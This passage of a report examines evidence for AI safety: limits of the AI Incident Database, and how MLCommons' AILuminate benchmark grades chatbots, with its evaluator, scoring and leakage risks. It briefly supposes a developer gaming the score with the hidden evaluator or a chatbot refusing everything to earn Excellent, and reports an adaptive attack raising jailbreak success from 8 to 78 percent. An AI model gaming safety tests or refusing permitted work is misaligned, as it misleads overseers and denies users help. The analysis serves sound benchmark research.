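Machine learning researchers have already used the entries as a benchmark. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used 815 incidents and 3,805 reports to test how well programs could match a new report to the right incident. Giving the programs the full text as well as the headline improved their ranking scores by 15 to 25 percentage points. Such programs could save the editors time, but the benchmark measures how well they file news stories, not whether any AI system is safe.

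For a safety benchmark, researchers would need the input that caused each failure, the correct answer, and comparable cases in which the system worked. The AI Incident Database has few of these. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public incident databases don't collect activity logs or details of the systems involved. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) adds that reports on several crashes of the same car model often contain no technical details to tell them apart. At that time, annotators had classified the technical causes of only 188 incidents, and they marked some of those causes as "potential" because they were educated guesses.

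The labels are also uncertain. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,331 incidents involving children, 47 of them from this database. Agreement between its annotators on what had gone wrong was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.8.

The entries are more promising as a source of scenarios. McGregor gives the example of a Chinese system that accused a woman of jaywalking because her picture was on the side of a bus. An engineer who reads this entry can add pictures of people on vehicles to the test data for a self-driving car, a case that a hazard workshop might have missed. Entries can also help engineers rate severity. Jiao and colleagues describe a school's weapons detector that mistook a bag of chips for a gun, after which armed police handcuffed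 a student. On an image benchmark, this would count as one false alarm, but the harm came from sending armed police before anyone had checked the image.

### Biased samples and missing denominators

Journalists don't write about a random sample of failures. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that incident databases miss unreported events and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Database editors also influence the sample. In early 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) added incidents from concentrated searches of news in the Balkans, so an increase in entries from that region is weak evidence that AI there became more dangerous.

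Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, used the database to report that AI incidents had risen by 50 percent year over year from 2022 to 2024. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, whose co-authors include McGregor, explain that such a count mixes three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

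Suppose that use of the systems doubles, harm per use halves, and journalists report 15 percent of harms instead of 10. The number of reported harms rises by 50 percent even though the systems have become twice as safe.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend estimating use and harm separately, and declining to answer when the evidence is too weak. New laws may not help outsiders much, because the rules on reporting serious AI incidents in the EU, California and New York don't require authorities to publish the reports they receive. The California and New York rules also cover only a few developers and the most extreme harms.

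The SafetyAI experiment's models learned only from accidents, so they estimate what kind of injury an accident would cause, but not how likely an accident is. A site manager would need both to calculate risk. Estimating that likelihood would require records of similar work in which nobody got hurt.

Even an accurate forecast of accidents wouldn't show how to prevent them. If a model associates ladders with fractures, that may be because people use ladders to work at height. Replacing the ladders with scaffolding might prevent falls, or it might expose more workers to the same height for longer. To find out, researchers would have to compare sites that made the change with similar sites that didn't, preferably choosing at random which sites make the change.

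### Who shares, who collaborates and who acts

The evidence of shared use is strongest for the AI Incident Database, since both Russo's group and the reliability researchers behind DR-AIR have worked with its entries. The database has also led to some joint work. In February 2024, UL Research Institutes, a safety-science organisation, announced a partnership with the non-profit that runs the database, and staff from both wrote the paper on lessons for editors. As with the driving datasets, the clearest collaboration is among the people who build and maintain the resource.

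There is less evidence of adoption in practice. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), which uses language models to classify the database's incidents, reports that its results appeared in the *World Disasters Report* and in TIME. That coverage shows public interest, but it falls far short of adoption in a safety standard. SafetyAI's members are better placed to act on results because they run the sites where injuries happen. Tixier and Hallowell suggest delivering forecasts through an app, but they don't report that any site changed its work as a result.

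Companies and researchers do collaborate through the council, but its secrecy prevents other researchers from using the pooled records. Without releasing any records, the council could let outsiders send their models to the research team, which would score them on accidents it had kept secret, much as NIST did for speech recognition. Member companies would still not see one another's data, and the scores would provide the first independent test of the claim that pooling helps.

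## Safety benchmarks for language models

Chatbot companies already face the kind of secret test that the construction companies' pool lacks. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of technology companies and universities, runs AILuminate, a benchmark that measures how often a chatbot gives harmful answers. More than a hundred researchers and engineers helped develop it. Few of them seem to be safety engineers of the kind who work on cars and aircraft, because "safety" has a second meaning in AI research.

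### Two meanings of safety

Safety engineers deal with physical harm, but a "safety researcher" at an AI company is more likely to study any harm from general-purpose AI systems, such as persuasive scams or assistance with biological weapons.

The National Academies committee left this wider subject out of its report because the concerns are "broader and less well defined" than those of safety-critical engineering. It regards physical safety as one part of AI safety and says that leaving out the other parts doesn't make them less urgent.

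Investigators can usually establish whether a car hit someone, but reasonable people disagree about whether an answer is hateful. A benchmark for hateful answers therefore needs a written policy before anyone can count errors.

The two groups also use the same words differently. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) includes law and finance among "high-risk and safety-critical domains", although a bad investment does not injure anyone and falls outside the committee's definition. But the paper's definition of a hazard, a "source or situation with a potential for harm", comes from an international engineering standard, and most safety engineers would accept it.

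### The working group and its first version

When MLCommons set up its AI safety working group at the end of 2023, developers had many safety tests but no common one. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. By March 2024, researchers had used only 12 of them on leading models. MLCommons had experience with common tests because it also runs MLPerf, which compares the speed of AI hardware.

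The working group's meetings typically drew more than 100 people from companies such as Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, universities including Stanford and Oxford, and research organisations such as RAND. Vidgen and colleagues list expertise in machine learning, policy, governance and "trust and safety", the field that deals with abuse on online platforms. They also thank people from Ofcom (the UK communications regulator), the Antisemitism Policy Trust and the Human Trafficking Foundation for outside help. These advisers know a lot about harmful content, but that expertise is different from safety engineering skills such as estimating how often a brake will fail.

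Version 0.5 had 43,090 prompts, which the group produced from templates, covering seven of 13 planned hazard categories. The group tested more than a dozen models on them without naming the models, and warned against using the results to judge any system's safety. It mainly wanted comments on the method before releasing version 1.0.

### AILuminate's categories, prompts and evaluator

Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe version 1.0, which has 12 hazard categories in three groups.

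| Group | Categories | An answer that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons | Instructions for making nerve gas |
| Non-physical | Non-violent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation, intellectual property | Help with laundering money |
| Contextual | Specialised advice, sexual content | Financial advice without a disclaimer |

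Raters judge what an answer does as well as its topic, so they can make distinctions that would be impossible with a list of forbidden subjects. A chatbot is allowed to explain what anthrax is, but not to help someone produce it. It is also allowed to write a story in which a character encourages a bank robbery, but not to encourage one in its own voice.

Contractors supplied 24,000 English prompts, which MLCommons divided equally into a practice set for developers and a secret official set. Each set has 1,000 prompts per category. Some prompts imitate a naive user who directly asks for something harmful, and others imitate a user who tries a simple trick, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. None imitate an expert attacker. Ghosh and colleagues report that only a tenth of the practice set is public, although MLCommons says on its website that all 12,000 practice prompts are.

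People can't easily read this many answers every time someone tests a chatbot, so several language models do most of the judging. To train some of these models, MLCommons hired companies to rate sample answers. Three people rated each answer, and the majority decided whether it broke the rules.

Each judging model assigns probabilities to "safe" and "unsafe", and the developers measure its uncertainty by the entropy

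H = −Σ p log p

where the sum covers the two verdicts. With natural logarithms, a model that is 99 percent sure of its verdict has an entropy of about 0.06, and one that is 60 percent sure has an entropy of 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69. By adjusting a threshold on this number, the developers can trade missed violations against false alarms. They designed the evaluator to miss as few violations as possible and accepted a high rate of false alarms in return.

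MLCommons doesn't disclose which models it uses to evaluate responses or how it combines their outputs. A developer who knew this could use the same evaluator as a filter inside a chatbot and get a perfect score without making the chatbot perfectly safe.

### From one prompt to a grade

Suppose a chatbot gets a prompt about how much of a common painkiller a person can take each day, and it replies with only a number. The answer breaks the rules on specialised advice because it has no disclaimer. If the chatbot had added "check with a doctor", it would have passed even if the number was dangerously wrong, because raters are instructed to ignore accuracy in this category.

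A chatbot's score S is the percentage of its answers that the evaluator classifies as violations. For most grades, MLCommons divides this by the score of a reference system:

S* = S / S(reference)

MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models among those that are fairly open and have fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their scores as the reference score. Ghosh and colleagues don't give these scores in their paper, so the last column below assumes a reference score of 1 percent, or 120 violations in 12,000 answers.

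| Grade | Rule | Violations in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | S at most 0.1 percent | 0–12 |
| Very Good | S* at most 0.5 | 13–60 |
| Good | S* between 0.5 and 1.5 | 61–179 |
| Fair | S* from 1.5 to just under 3 | 180–359 |
| Poor | S* of 3 or more | 360 or more |

If the chatbot has 96 violations, including the painkiller answer, S is 0.8 percent, S* is 0.8 and the overall grade is Good. The painkiller answer also counts towards the separate grade for specialised advice. If 40 of the chatbot's 1,000 answers in that category are violations, compared with 20 for the reference system, S* is 2 and the category grade is Fair.

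The evaluator's errors make these grades less certain. If it wrongly flags a similar number of harmless answers from the chatbot and the reference system, S* moves towards 1. Suppose the chatbot really has 60 violations and the reference system 120, which would earn the chatbot a Very Good. If the evaluator also flags 1 percent of the harmless answers from each, the totals become about 179 and 239, S* rises to 0.75 and the grade falls to Good. Ghosh and colleagues are therefore only partly right to argue that false alarms matter less than one might expect because they affect the reference system too. They acknowledge that a result's margin of error can span several grades.

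### How much safety engineering went into the design

Ghosh and colleagues define risk as safety engineers do, by combining probability and severity, but they say they did not develop their categories for assessing the risk of actual harm. Under the National Academies committee's formula, the overall score treats every category as equally likely and every violation as equally harmful. A chatbot that left out 60 disclaimers would get the same overall grade as one that gave 60 sets of instructions for making chemical weapons. The category grades would show the difference, but MLCommons intends the overall grade for non-specialists deciding whether to buy or release a system, and they may not look further.

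AILuminate also doesn't test whether a chatbot refuses harmless requests, the equivalent of SMIRK's ghost braking, so a chatbot that refused everything would be graded Excellent. MLCommons' rules discourage developers from making a chatbot refuse whole topics to raise its score, but you couldn't tell from the score whether they had done so.

Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, used AILuminate's public prompts and four other benchmarks to test filters that block harmful requests. They found no harmless prompts in any of the five, so they added 600 from other public datasets. Llama Guard 3, a widely used filter, wrongly flagged 4.8 percent of the harmless prompts, and a much smaller model they trained to imitate it flagged 3.8 percent.

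The number of prompts is also too small to support some claims. If a chatbot has no violations in a category's 1,000 prompts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3 percent on its violation rate. That is three times the limit for an Excellent rating, and the bound assumes that the prompts are a random sample of real requests, which they aren't.

Some parts of the design come closer to safety engineering. MLCommons states that the benchmark is meant for general-purpose chatbots, tested with one question and one answer at a time, and users of the standard can leave out a contextual category that doesn't apply to their product. In one pilot study, psychiatrists at Stanford graded prompts about self-harm by how suicidal the user seemed, which could eventually support a severity rating. Ghosh and colleagues say a later version may include the psychiatrists' categories.

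The clearest use of safety engineering's methods was on the benchmark itself. While building version 0.5, the developers listed problems that could give people a false sense of safety, along with possible fixes. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) explains how this list became the starting point for BenchRisk, a method for judging a benchmark's reliability. According to MLCommons' *Resources*, members of the working group developed the reliability test with researchers from UL Research Institutes, the safety-science organisation that works with the AI Incident Database.

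The AILuminate paper includes an early version of this list, which states what could go wrong at each stage and which precautions MLCommons took. For the risk that the prompts don't reflect real use, it lists three precautions, such as collecting prompts from chatbots already in use, and records that MLCommons adopted none of them. Engineers who analyse how machines fail would recognise this approach and would probably want a similar list for the chatbots.

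The benchmark was joint work in the sense that people from a safety-science organisation helped to build it. Sean McGregor, who created the AI Incident Database and works at UL Research Institutes, is one of the paper's main authors. The authors' affiliations include NASA but no carmaker, airline or railway. The NASA affiliation doesn't show whether any of its aviation safety engineers took part.

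### Safety scores and general capability

A higher safety score may simply mean that a model is more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Safetywashing*. They combined many models' results on ordinary capability tests into one score per model, weighting the tests to capture the most variation between models. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score.

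Many of the safety rankings, including TruthfulQA's, closely matched the capability rankings. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, the practice that gives the paper its title. Other benchmarks, such as tests of resistance to deliberate attack, were much less closely related to capability. On a test of dangerous knowledge, more capable models were rated less safe because they knew more.

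A safety engineer might not object if scores on a safety benchmark correlate with capability, because a pedestrian detector that makes fewer errors is usually safer, whatever the reason. The correlation matters more to someone deciding how to spend money on safety research, since a score that would have risen anyway is poor evidence that the research worked.

Low capability can also make a model look safe. In an MLCommons pilot study with images, some open models seemed safe only because they had misunderstood the request. A more capable successor might understand the same request and comply, which would lower its safety score. MLCommons publishes models' AILuminate grades, so outsiders could check whether the grades correlate with capability.

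### How shared tests lose value

Even a well-designed benchmark can become less informative after publication. Vidgen and colleagues warn that public prompts may end up in the web pages that developers use to train later models, and that those models could then repeat memorised answers. Developers can also deliberately tune a model to the test.

Cruz Filho and colleagues show one way to avoid accidental leakage. They computed a digital fingerprint of every prompt and removed any training prompt whose fingerprint matched a test prompt's. This catches identical copies but misses a prompt with one word changed, so they also describe an optional second step that looks for near-copies. Outsiders can't verify that a company has done the same unless it lets them inspect its training data.

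Keeping the prompts secret helps, but it is difficult. MLCommons has to send the prompts to a company to test a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers, and it lists this as a possible failure. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reports that none of the first models tested had been exposed to the prompts beforehand. The same may not be true of later models from those companies. MLCommons therefore has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set and use to check for overfitting.

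Faulty items are another problem. Fifteen volunteers each checked 30 to 50 AILuminate prompts for realism, or at most 750 checks in total, but the English sets alone contain 24,000 prompts. The scoring can also assign a violation to the wrong category. If a prompt about defamation leads a chatbot to help with fraud, the violation lowers the grade for defamation. On September 1, 2026, the research institute Ai2 released BenchMIRT, a method for checking benchmarks prompt by prompt to find out which abilities they measure. According to Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, the method can also help researchers build smaller and more focused tests.

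A benchmark becomes saturated when nearly every model does so well that the scores no longer separate them. AILuminate's relative grades delay this because the reference system should improve over time. In the example above, a chatbot with a score of 0.8 percent was graded Good. If the reference score later fell from 1 percent to 0.4 percent, the same chatbot would be graded only Fair. A buyer would learn how the chatbot compares with current models, but couldn't tell from the grades alone whether chatbots in general had become safer.

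A fixed set of prompts can also become too easy while real attackers get better. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval used a program that revised its prompts based on a model's responses. In fewer than five rounds, the prompts' success rate rose from 8 to 78 percent. Techniques that worked on one model often worked less well on others, so no single list of prompts would test all models equally hard.

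### What the remedies cost

Version 0.5 was almost completely open. Anyone could read its prompts and rating instructions, although the group withheld the models' answers because some might help criminals. Ghosh and colleagues report that outsiders can freely read only 1,200 of AILuminate's 24,000 prompts and can't inspect the exact models its evaluator uses. Outsiders can look for faults in the public sample but have to trust MLCommons about the rest. Vidgen and colleagues foresaw that keeping prompts private would reduce trust, and considered delaying their publication by about six months as a compromise.

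DualChem, a recent chemistry benchmark, is also secret. Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, built it with a centre at NIST. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that DualChem has 600 questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, and that Scale compared about 30 models' judgements of how dangerous each question was with experts' judgements. The models often disagreed with the experts, and they usually answered even when they recognised a possible danger. The expert severity ratings bring DualChem closer than AILuminate to what the National Academies committee wants, but outsiders can't check the ratings if the questions stay private.

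Rotating the tests has a different drawback, because scores from one version can't be compared with scores from another. MLCommons requires developers to label results from old versions as obsolete. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives an idea of how quickly general tests of language models go out of use. The company's current index has nine tests, while its list of "legacy" tests has 14, including earlier versions of some of the nine.

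New prompts, raters and computing also cost money. MLCommons relies partly on sponsors, and companies that sponsored AILuminate could have their models included in the first published results. Many of the companies whose models MLCommons tests also belong to its working group. To limit the conflict of interest, MLCommons divides its board seats among universities, small companies and large companies, and it can ban developers who break the testing rules. MLCommons is more independent than a company that grades its own chatbot, but less independent than NIST was when it scored speech recognition programs.

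### Who uses AILuminate

MLCommons added a French version of AILuminate in February 2025 and announced it at the AI summit in Paris, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that 109 models have been tested on AILuminate and its newer offshoots, which include a draft benchmark for resistance to deliberate attacks. Cruz Filho and colleagues used AILuminate independently when they built their filter in Brazil. They based the filter's seven categories on AILuminate's 12 so that others could compare their results, and they didn't have to consult a safety engineer to do it.

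There are early signs of adoption. MLCommons reports that two international standards on testing AI cite its benchmarks as examples, though a citation doesn't oblige anyone to run them. MLCommons is also contributing to a third standard, on assessing systems that generate text, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) lists as a draft.

In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. It plans to offer developers private tests before they release a model and to summarise the results in a risk label for buyers. The label could help buyers use the benchmark in purchasing decisions, but it would give even less detail than the overall grade, which already omits how severe the violations were.

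By contrast, a newer MLCommons group, which includes several banks, is developing benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) in financial services. MLCommons' *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), a letter to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, argues against general claims that an agent is "safe". It proposes that each claim specify where the agent operates, what it may and may not do, and which controls the bank has in place. Safety cases limit their claims in similar ways, although the harm here is financial.
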